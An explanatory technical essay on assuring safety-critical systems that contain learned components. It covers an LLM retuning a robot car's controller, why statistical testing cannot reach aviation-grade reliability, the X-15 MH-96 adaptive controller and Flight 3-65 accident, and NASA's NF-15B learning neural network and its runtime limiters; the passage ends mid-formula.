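# Learned components that read sensor and text data and adapt safety-critical systems

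## How a learned component can change the system around it

A safety-critical system is one whose misbehaviour can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft's flight controls, an infusion pump or a car's brakes. Engineers traditionally wrote the rules for such systems by hand. Some systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It may read a sensor stream (continuous measurements from instruments), a text stream (notes, logs, messages or instructions) or both, and its output may alter how the rest of the system works. It can retune a controller, switch the system to another mode, trigger a treatment or steer a vehicle. Engineers call such a change an adaptation. Adaptation lets a system cope with conditions its designers did not foresee, but it also makes the system harder to approve, because people base approval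 largely on how the system behaved before the change.

### From a passenger's request to a gentler corner

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-tenth-scale robot car that illustrates the whole path from input to changed behaviour. The car carries a language model, a learned component trained on large amounts of text that reads and writes language. A more conventional program, a model predictive controller, sets the steering and acceleration. At a fixed rate, it predicts the car's motion over a short horizon and, within set limits, picks the commands with the lowest sum of weighted penalties. The penalties are for straying from the planned line, missing the target speed, pointing the wrong way or changing the controls abruptly. The limits cover speed, steering angle and distance from the road's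 edge.

Suppose a passenger feels unwell and asks for a smoother ride. The language model receives the request together with about two seconds of the car's own data (position, speed and distance to the track boundaries) and checks whether the driving matches the request. Only if it doesn't match, the model writes a short instruction, for example to reduce sideways acceleration. In another step, a language model reads that instruction alongside a description of the controller and outputs new numbers for the penalties and limits. Ordinary software extracts the numbers and passes them to the controller. The controller then solves the same problem as before with, say, a heavier penalty on abrupt steering, and the car corners more gently.

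The language model does not steer the car directly, and the controller keeps running while the model produces an answer. Baumann and colleagues argue that the controller therefore preserves safety, but this is true only in a limited sense. A model predictive controller respects the limits it is given, and in this design the language model can adjust those limits, including the margin the car keeps from the road's edge. The controller could obey a limit and still drive unsafely if the language model had loosened that limit too far. Someone therefore has to decide how far each limit may move, and the language model must not be able to change that decision.

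### The loop and the parameter map

Software engineers call this arrangement MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, trace it to a 2003 paper by Kephart and Chess. The monitoring step gathers data about the system and its surroundings. The analysis step checks whether the system is meeting its goals and, if not, works out the options. The planning step chooses an option and how to reach it, and the execution step carries out the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. In the robot car, the two-second snapshot is the monitoring step, the language model analyses and plans, and the software that delivers the new numbers executes the plan.

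The whole loop is the managing system, and what it adjusts (here the controller, the motors and the wheels) is the managed system. In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) note that only the managed system acts on the world, so a search for dangers can focus on how that system interacts with its surroundings. The managing system can still contribute to an accident by selecting an unsafe adaptation. Diemert and Weber also require that neither the new configuration nor the switch to it lead to danger. For example, two sets of steering gains may each be safe on a given road, but jumping from one to the other in mid-corner may be unsafe.

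Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, put the same structure into two lines. For a single system they come to this:

θ(tₖ) = Λ(D(tₖ), c(tₖ))

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)), from tₖ until the next update at tₖ₊₁

Here D is the history of measurements and events, and c is the written context, such as goals, instructions and earlier exchanges. The learned component Λ turns D and c into parameters θ. The fast controller κ computes the command u from the current state x and the last θ it received. The parameters can be targets, limits, thresholds, controller gains or a mode number.

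Most of the trouble comes from holding θ constant between updates. The component takes time to answer, so each new θ is based on data that are already out of date. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres for every second of that delay. If a call fails, the old value stays in force, which is harmless only while it still suits the road conditions. A language model may also return different parameters for identical inputs, or wrong ones. Du and Chan write the result as an ideal value plus an error and sketch stability conditions that assume large errors are rare. They also report that none of the surveys they reviewed gives a bound on the error that a stability analysis could use.

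### How tightly the component is coupled

How much an output matters depends on what stands between it and the physical world. Advice to a person has the least direct effect. An alarm suggests that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician decides what to do. Changing parameters has a more direct effect, though in the robot car a conventional controller still computes every command. Changing the mode goes further. A vehicle that switches from normal driving to pulling over replaces its goals and many of its limits in one step, so a wrong choice takes full effect immediately.

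The tightest coupling is when the learned component controls the system directly. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested five language models on regulating a temperature for about six hours. Every 60 seconds, the model read the current temperature, the ambient temperature and the target, and returned a heater setting and an on-off command for a fan, with a written explanation. In a further experiment, the two best models could try out a sequence of actions in a simulator, ten minutes ahead, before committing to one. This is workable because a temperature changes slowly. Du and Chan rule out language models for control loops that need an answer within milliseconds.

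*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, uses camera images to choose the points to which a robot's gripper should move. Conventional software carries out the path to each point, and there is no other learned component between the model and the robot.

Du and Chan divide the field slightly differently. They group parameter changes and mode changes together as supervision, and they treat interpretation of data as the loosest coupling and planning as the tightest short of direct action. Their main claim, that tighter coupling weakens the guarantees anyone can give, fits either division. At one extreme they cite LLM4PLC, which writes code for industrial controllers offline, so engineers can verify the code before it runs. At the other they cite RT-2, a model that issues robot actions itself and has essentially no formal guarantees.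 This ranking reflects how hard the guarantees are to prove, not how much harm a system can do. Loosely coupled systems can still cause serious harm, because a clinician who accepts every alarm provides no safeguard, and bad advice about a drug can do more damage than a badly set fan.

### What safety engineers mean by safe

Diemert and Weber's example of an imaginary water heater helps explain the vocabulary. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are at their worst. For the heater, the hazard is water flowing out above 90 °C for more than two seconds, whether or not anyone has a hand under the tap. The operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the range of environments and uses for which somebody has argued that the system is safe. The heater's would include a range of temperatures and flow rates for the incoming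 water. The safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A large safety case may be divided into modules, one per component.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Diemert and Weber imagine a delivery robot that navigates by the edges of pavements, some of which the city then paints bright red. The robot may no longer detect where the pavement ends, even though nothing in it has broken. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits, or fails safely, once conditions shift. Information crosses several boundaries between the sensor and the physical action,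 and its meaning, or how uncertain it is, can be lost at any of them.

### Three things called adaptation

The language model in the robot car is a frozen model: it adapts the system, but its own parameters do not change while the car drives. Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned the small on-board models beforehand on examples that a larger model, GPT-4o, had generated. In online learning, by contrast, a component changes its own parameters during operation. A periodic update replaces a frozen model with a retrained version between periods of operation.

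Only online learning and periodic updates change the component after testing. Online learning may change it at any time, possibly within the first hour of service. Periodic updates change it on known dates, so testers can examine a fixed version before each release. A frozen model stays as tested, but it can still put the surrounding system into a configuration that nobody tried, so the tests have to cover the system's configurations as well.

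Diemert and Weber's heater example illustrates why it matters when engineers can check those configurations. In one version, the managing system chooses among ten controller settings, and engineers have shown before delivery that each is safe throughout the operating conditions. A poor choice may heat the water slowly, but it creates no hazard. The set of settings can be infinite, such as a continuous range of gains, provided the proof covers all of it. Another version includes an aggressive setting that is safe only when the inflow is fast and below 2 °C. The heater must gather evidence that these conditions hold before it switches to that setting, and afterward its safety case holds only under them, so a warm spell would undermine it.

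In the most ambitious version, a neural network controls the heating, and its weights change during operation. There are far too many possible networks to check in advance, so the heater tests each candidate in a set of simulations before adopting it. It then tracks how long the outflow temperature is within 5 per cent of the 90 °C limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour. Diemert and Weber accept that this leaves real uncertainty about whether the adopted network is safe.

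They also describe a much simpler remedy, an independent monitor that measures the outflow temperature and, if it passes 90 °C, shuts a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The adaptation then no longer affects safety, as long as the monitor is independent and works. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup, is a similar but more elaborate approach.

A language model with frozen weights can still behave in some ways like a learning component. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, the weights of GPT-6 Astra do not change, but its text history grows to include every earlier observation described in text, every note the model wrote and every tool result. The same camera image can therefore lead to different movements early and late in a task. This history does not exist yet when testers evaluate the weights, so it seems sensible to count it among the operating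 conditions and to test with long and untidy histories.

### Why text is harder to bound

Physics largely limits the valid readings of a simple sensor. Liquid water at ordinary pressure lies between 0 and 100 °C, a jump of 40 degrees in a tenth of a second points to a broken thermometer, and an engineer can spread test points over the whole interval. Camera input is harder to bound because each pixel has a range but the scenes that pixels can form do not. Text has no physical limits and no reliable measure of what counts as a small change. For example, "The brakes feel fine now" adds one word to "The brakes feel fine" but suggests that something was wrong before. The meaning of a message also depends on who wrote it, when, and what came earlier.

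*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a passenger's instruction measurably changes the path a driving system plans, and that the change varies with phrasing, clarity and how well the words connect to things in the scene. A pilot study in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) found that transcribing speech adds another source of variation. The researchers present this result as motivation for further work and not as a benchmark, so it does not establish an error rate. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024), researchers drove a full-size Lexus on a test track and sorted instructions into three levels, from plain commands to requests whose meaning is only implied. Testers can use these levels to organise their sentences, but the levels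 do not measure how much a new sentence differs from those already tested.

Control theory often relies on such a distance. Many proofs assume that a small change in a component's input changes its output by no more than a fixed multiple of that change, a property called Lipschitz continuity. This property lets an engineer allow for a thermometer that reads one degree high. Language models lack it, as Du and Chan note, and have no built-in bound on their output.

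Even a carefully designed system can let a user's false statement into its safety calculation. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulate a car that must keep its lane on a slippery road. A language model turns the driver's words into a definition of the safe region and an initial belief about tyre grip, which a statistical estimator revises as measurements come in. A fast inner loop allows only commands that keep the expected probability of staying safe above a chosen threshold. The theorem behind this is sound, but the system computes that probability from its current belief about the road. If a driver says an icy road is dry, the system can therefore, for a while, certify commands as if the road were dry. Measurements should correct the belief, and between runs the language model can use the recorded data to correct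 what the driver told it, but the car may reach an icy bend first.

Limiting what the text can cause is more dependable than trying to control the text itself. If fixed software clips every parameter in θ to a range chosen beforehand, no message can move a parameter outside its range. Engineers then have to show that every permitted combination of values is safe, which is hard, but it involves analyzing numbers rather than text.

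### How much testing would be enough

For the most demanding uses, testing the complete system cannot replace analysis because the tests would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain where aviation's target comes from. Regulators ask that a catastrophic failure be unlikely to happen even once in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. Those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the target is a failure rate of roughly one in a billion hours.

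The standard calculation uses the failure model that Butler and Finelli (1993) apply to such programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers must run the system without failure for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 billion hours.

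| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system on test | 1,000 identical systems on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A different statistical method does not support the position either. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer with no prior opinion about the program. After seeing it run for t hours without failure, this observer should expect a one-half chance that it will run for another t hours without failure, even if t is a billion.

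Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that the test inputs resemble real use, that somebody can recognise a wrong output, and that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability varies over time needs even more testing, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each moment of interest. This may well apply to a component that learns online.

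A team that retrains the model to fix a minor fault cannot simply apply the old version's years of failure-free running to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is true even of ordinary software, because a repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make things. To be as confident as before, the team needs assurance that the repair added nothing dangerous, and the only way they see to get it is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The team cannot rely on the new version's close resemblance to the old one either, because nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs from which to work out how much of the old record still applies.

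Statistical models of how programs improve as bugs are fixed do not remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs and found that removing the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. It would take this long because early testing finds the large faults and leaves ones that rarely appear.

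Retraining probably makes these problems worse. A programmer who corrects ten lines of code can often say which functions they affect, but retraining may change many weights at once. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the inner workings of learned components too opaque for the understanding that traditional assurance requires.

Aircraft could not be certified without that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if good design evidence makes engineers 95 per cent confident that a system contains no relevant faults, n failure-free hours support a forecast of about 10n more, compared with n from testing alone. An operator can start with a small fleet and a modest claim, then extend the claim as experience accumulates. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected that early users then carry more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the risk acceptable where the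 initial confidence is well founded. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, so software updates and changed surroundings each need a separate argument.

Faster computers have helped somewhat. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that faster simulation allowed far more testing, but that it was now uncertain whether the simulator and the program that marks its results could be trusted. They also rejected the idea that their work had set one numerical limit for all software, since what anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and the evidence.

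Building several versions of a program and letting them vote is not enough either, because the versions can fail together. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have.

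The remaining option is to rely less on the component. Under draft guidance for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s, no one was to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and separate protection had to provide any further reliability needed (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Supporting even that failure rate at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. After each retraining, the count starts again unless someone can show why the earlier results still apply.

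## Adaptive flight control on the X-15 and the NASA F-15

Aircraft engineers had to test systems that change in operation long before they flew neural networks. In December 1961, NASA began flying an X-15 rocket plane whose control system, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, adjusted a few of its own settings in flight. The MH-96 followed hand-written rules and did not learn from data, but it could still reach settings that nobody had tested. Forty-five years later, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight, and put much stricter limits on what the network could do.

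### Raising the gain to the edge of oscillation

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet (14 km), and a typical flight lasted 12 minutes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the aircraft with the MH-96 climbed as high as 354,200 feet (108 km), where there is almost no air, and also flew fast through much denser air. A degree of tail movement has almost no effect at the top of the climb but a large effect lower down. The control system therefore has to vary its gain, the number of degrees it moves a control surface for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation rate.

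The MH-96 first passed the pilot's stick movement through a simple model of how the aircraft should respond, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It then subtracted the aircraft's actual rotation rate from the model's rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly.

Such a loop works best at high gain. In the simplest model, a feedback loop with total gain k delivers a fraction k/(1 + k) of the commanded rate. With k = 9, the aircraft achieves 90 per cent of the command, and if thinner air halves the control surfaces' effect, and therefore k, it still achieves 82 per cent. With k = 1, the same halving cuts the response from 50 to 33 per cent. But every loop has delays, and above a critical gain each correction comes so late that it makes the error worse, and the aircraft oscillates.

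The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until the system was about to oscillate, then backed off. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as follows:

y = |G δ| − k₀

δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that keeps only the frequencies at which instability would first appear, and k₀ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when it was negative. The designers did not need air-data measurements or an accurate model of the aircraft.

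This worked well for most of the programme. In 65 flights, NASA counted only two persistent failures that affected the system's performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. On the ground, technicians found eight other failed electronic components. The MH-96 helped most on re-entry, when it damped the aircraft's swings before the air grew dense. In denser air, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s. The system also worked well when the airframe changed. On some flights, a coat of experimental heat-shield material made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other, and the aircraft handled no worse.

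An aircraft's trim normally changes when the landing gear comes down, and the pilot takes this as confirmation that the lever worked. The same compensation in the MH-96 cancelled this change, and pilots were somewhat uncomfortable about losing the cue.

### How the gain could end up too high

The rule's assumption that the filtered signal shows how close the system is to instability was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence and quick stick movements also produced activity at the relevant frequencies, so the gain dropped when the pilot needed it. Slack in the mechanical linkage caused the opposite error during descent. The gain had risen to its maximum at high altitude, as intended, and should have fallen as the control surfaces became more effective. But the slack absorbed small oscillations, so the gain stayed too high until a larger disturbance occurred.

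The surfaces also could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. To follow a sinusoidal oscillation of 10 degrees each way, once a second, a surface would have to reach 63 degrees per second. With the 26-degree-per-second limit, it instead traces a triangular wave that reaches only 6.5 degrees each way and lags by about 0.14 seconds. This extra delay makes the control loop less stable just when the controller's commands are most demanding.

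According to NASA, these faults could combine when a large, slow command saturated the electronics and masked the small, fast signals that the gain computer needed. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, after which it sustained itself. On two flights, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a pitch command that used all their available movement left none for roll.

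The MH-96 started with a limit on its authority, which might have contained the problem. Its servos could move the tail surfaces only part of their travel around a trim position. But the designers added a loop that moved the pitch trim position, which gave the system full authority in pitch.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, describe Major Michael Adams's last flight second by second. Adams separated from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the electrical system until 10:33:53. At 10:31:28 Adams reported malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. He then rocked the wings as planned, but banked further than specified, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At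 10:32:28 he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, but ground controllers kept telling him that he looked "real good".

At 10:33:05, just past the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this, but apparently forgot. He also seems to have read his attitude indicator as if it were in its usual mode, but it was in one that pilots used only occasionally. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

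The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, after three turns, and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died. Dydek and colleagues put the break-up at about 65,000 feet, under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

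### Competing explanations of the loss

Engineers long blamed the adaptive controller for the crash of X-15 Flight 3-65. Slides accompanying a later F-15 paper by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, attribute the decline of research on adaptive control to the crash. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

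Dydek and colleagues tested in simulation whether the MH-96 could have caused the loss of the aircraft. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of control effectiveness on the right side of the tail, starting 80 seconds into the flight. Their simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off heading, entered a spin and developed the oscillation, but it did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same loss of effectiveness. When a surface cannot move as far as the controller demands, part of the resulting error comes from that limit rather than from the aircraft's behaviour. The modern controller calculates that part, subtracts it and adapts only to the remainder, which lets its designers prove stability under stated assumptions.

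Dydek and colleagues conclude from this that today's methods would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, which seems too strong. They had no flight recordings of the accident, and their 80 per cent loss is one fault that could have produced much of what happened, not a measurement of what failed. They also modelled a limit on how far the surfaces could move, 30 degrees each way, but on the real aircraft the surfaces' maximum speed mattered too. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), likewise describes a controller that accommodates limits on how far the surfaces can move.

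Other reanalyses identify a different start to the accident. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found from reconstructed flight data that electrical, control and instrument failures had strongly affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues name two causes: managers had not required environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft, as designed, nor ground control alerted Adams to what was failing. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the flight at the first clear signs of trouble.

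They list the MH-96 only as a contributing factor, but an important one. They conclude that its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the system off. On this account, which seems the best supported, the accident began for other reasons and the adaptive controller then made it unsurvivable. The only protection against the controller's known tendency to oscillate at high gain was for an overloaded pilot to remember to switch it off.

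### A neural network that learned in flight

NASA's F-15 programme aimed to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. Its NF-15B, tail number 837, had two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. Software could imitate damage by changing how the canards responded or by freezing one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. In early 2006 the project began flying a neural network that adjusted itself without first identifying what had gone wrong.

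Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the control loop. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the response of a well-behaved aircraft. A simplified model of the real aircraft calculates the control-surface positions that should produce the desired acceleration. Because that model is imperfect, a conventional controller measures the difference between the desired and actual motion, called the tracking error, and adds a correction based on the error's current size, accumulated total and rate of change.

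The network adds another correction. It is very small by current standards, with 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. Each weight wᵢ multiplies one input bᵢ, such as the commanded pitch acceleration or the angle of attack, and the network's output for that axis is the sum:

U = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Eighty times a second, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = −G (e bᵢ + L |e| wᵢ) Δt

where e is an error signal built from the tracking error, G sets the speed of learning, and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. The first term changes a weight most when the error is large and that weight's input is active. The second pulls the weight back towards zero. With the F-15's sign convention, a negative weight on the pitch command strengthens the response.

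For example, suppose the commanded pitch acceleration is 10 degrees per second squared, e is 4 and G is 0.005. Ignoring the pull towards zero, the weight on that command changes by 0.0025 at each step, or 0.2 in one second. The network then contributes 2 degrees per second squared, a fifth of the original command. If the aircraft tracks better as a result, e shrinks and the learning slows.

The designers also made the network learn only from errors above set thresholds, called dead zones. To choose the thresholds, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft, recorded the error signals and set the thresholds at 120 per cent of those values.

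A mathematical proof showed that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay bounded, but not that they would stay small enough for the airframe to survive. The engineers therefore limited the network's authority separately.

### Limits outside the network

The network ran on a single research processor, while the control laws ran on a system with four redundant channels. NASA applied its stricter Class A software standard to the control system and Class B to the network's software. Bosworth's slides *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* show the safety limits on the controller's side of the connection between the two. A fault in the network's processor could therefore cause a bad command but could not alter the software that checked it.

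Each weight in the network had a maximum size. If the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles, rotation rates or accelerations, the flight computers disconnected the network and switched to the conventional control laws. These safeguards were not enough in the simulations described in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009). In one, a fault suddenly demanded a hard pitch-up. The flight computers disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll fault, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the network stayed connected.

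The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which places a window around the network's command and slowly moves the window towards the command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. At the edge, the limiter slows the command to the window's speed, starts a timer and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge too long, the limiter disconnects the network. A command outside a fixed outer range also triggers a disconnection.

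With this limiter, the same simulated pitch fault peaked at about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues also injected faults every half second throughout demanding manoeuvres, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They did not fly conditions where simulated loads exceeded 80 per cent of the design limit, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs brought the loads below it.

The published pitch settings show what the limiter can guarantee. With a stabilator jammed at its trim position, the settings after the first few seconds are 52 degrees per second squared for the window, 90 degrees per second cubed for the drift and 0.10 seconds for the timer. The outer range is 300 degrees per second squared. A hypothetical example is a fault that makes the network's output jump from zero to 250 degrees per second squared, assuming the window extends 52 either side of its centre.

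Without the limiter, a command of 250 degrees per second squared lasting a tenth of a second would give the aircraft a pitch rate of 25 degrees per second, if it followed the command fully. With the limiter, the command jumps to 52 and then rises slowly to 61 before the timer runs out, so the aircraft gains less than 6 degrees per second. This result holds whatever the network has learned, so nobody has to analyse the weights to establish it.

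The limiter can permit wrong commands. A wrong command that grows at 80 degrees per second cubed never reaches the edge of the window, because the window can move at 90. It would take 3.75 seconds to reach the outer range. The separate limit on pitch rate, 60 degrees per second in the wider of the two permitted envelopes, would disconnect the network after about 1.2 seconds if nothing else corrected the motion. A command that swings between plus and minus 40 degrees per second squared once a second stays inside the window indefinitely, though by itself it would rock the aircraft by about 6 degrees per second each way. The limiter cannot distinguish that harmful oscillation from a useful correction of the same size.

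In some of the most severe simulated failures, a tight limiter disconnected the network within a few time steps, just when the network might have been useful.

### Better margins, but weights that kept moving

The network did best when software made the aircraft less stable in pitch by reversing the normal response of the canards. Test pilots moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, and engineers used the aircraft's response to calculate its stability margins. The gain margin here is how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports these values:

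| Canard multiplier (more negative is less stable) | Gain margin without learning | Gain margin with learning | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

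At −1.50, the loop could lose 18 per cent of its gain without learning and 44 per cent with it. Tolerable delay improved less than phase margin did, because the network made the loop act faster and a given delay therefore took up more of a cycle. Dividing each phase margin by the frequency at which it applies gives a tolerable delay of about 0.15 seconds without learning and 0.21 seconds with it.

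Stability margins apply to a system with fixed settings, but the network's weights were changing, so Bosworth held them at their average during each test. When a pilot repeated the frequency test at −1.50 without resetting the network, the weights kept moving, and the one on the pitch command reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the higher gain reduced its margin at high frequencies, and a resonance began to appear. Further increases in gain might have made the structure vibrate.

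The learning rule reduced tracking error but had no term for stability margin. A higher gain usually reduces tracking error until the aircraft is close to oscillating. Bosworth notes that the adaptation would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun. The MH-96 measured oscillation directly, though often poorly.

### Convergence and persistent excitation

For a network like this to be predictable, its weights should converge, so that after enough flying, more manoeuvres no longer change them. A small tracking error does not guarantee convergence, because different sets of weights can produce the same output for the inputs seen so far.

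Suppose the right correction after some damage is 0.3 times the pitch command, regardless of the roll command. If the pilot always gives equal pitch and roll commands, weights of 0.3 on pitch and 0 on roll produce zero error, but so do weights of 0.1 and 0.2, so learning can stop at either pair. If it stops at 0.1 and 0.2 and the pilot later pulls straight back, those weights supply only a third of the correction, and learning starts again.

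Control theorists call the missing condition persistent excitation. The inputs must keep varying in enough independent ways to distinguish every weight from the others. In symbols, there must be a time T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ b(s) b(s)ᵀ ds ≥ α I, integrated from t to t + T

where b is the list of inputs and I is the identity matrix. In the example, pitch and roll commands are always equal, so one combination of inputs, their difference, is always zero, and no positive α exists.

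In the NASA F-15 flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that pilots flying with a frozen stabilator unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to keep the aircraft level, so the pitch and roll signals became correlated. Deliberately shaking the aircraft would reduce that correlation, but few pilots would want that soon after real damage.

The weights can keep changing even when the inputs are varied. In the frequency tests, the stick movements became faster than any F-15 could follow, so some error would have remained whatever the weights were, and the network kept adjusting to it. Ordinary flying does not include such tests, but Bosworth suggests that gusts or abrupt evasive manoeuvres could have a similar effect. If the weights keep changing, there is no final version to examine, which is one reason nobody certified such a system for service.

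### A frozen tail surface and two learners

Freezing the left stabilator, a different kind of damage, halved the pitching force from a pitch command and made the command also roll the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

The failure was less troublesome than the engineers expected. One pilot rated precise tracking at 5 when first encountering it and improved that to 3 on a later flight, before the network had helped, because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. When the network was learning too, the ratings showed no consistent improvement. The coupling between pitch and roll fell by about 30 per cent in one case, and the aircraft felt more responsive in pitch. But the other pilot twice rated sideways tracking at 7 because of a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the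 pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. A larger weight on the roll command itself would have restored a normal response, and the limit on that weight was more than three times its actual value. The weight did not grow because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, the range of errors too small to trigger learning, even during the oscillation. The engineers had sized the dead zone to prevent unnecessary learning in a healthy aircraft, which made it too large for the damaged one.

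### The 2009 redesign

Burken and colleagues found a deeper problem in the choice of inputs. One input included the conventional controller's correction, which is calculated from the same tracking error as the learning signal, so the correction and the learning signal usually had the same sign. For example, if an input b were equal to the error signal e, the learning term would contain e², which is never negative, so the weight could grow in only one direction.

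Delay made this worse, because signals took four or five time steps, or 50 to 62 milliseconds, to pass between the network's processor and the flight computers. Every stick movement produced some tracking error that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the gain rose and the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error for the network to learn from. The weight limits and large dead zones had been restraining this feedback loop.

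The redesigned network no longer used the controller's correction as an input. It had one dead zone for each axis instead of one for each input, set at 2 degrees per second in roll. It used the aircraft's sideslip, the angle between its nose and its direction of travel, to learn in yaw. It also learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, by replacing the learning speed G with

G / (1 + bᵀRb)

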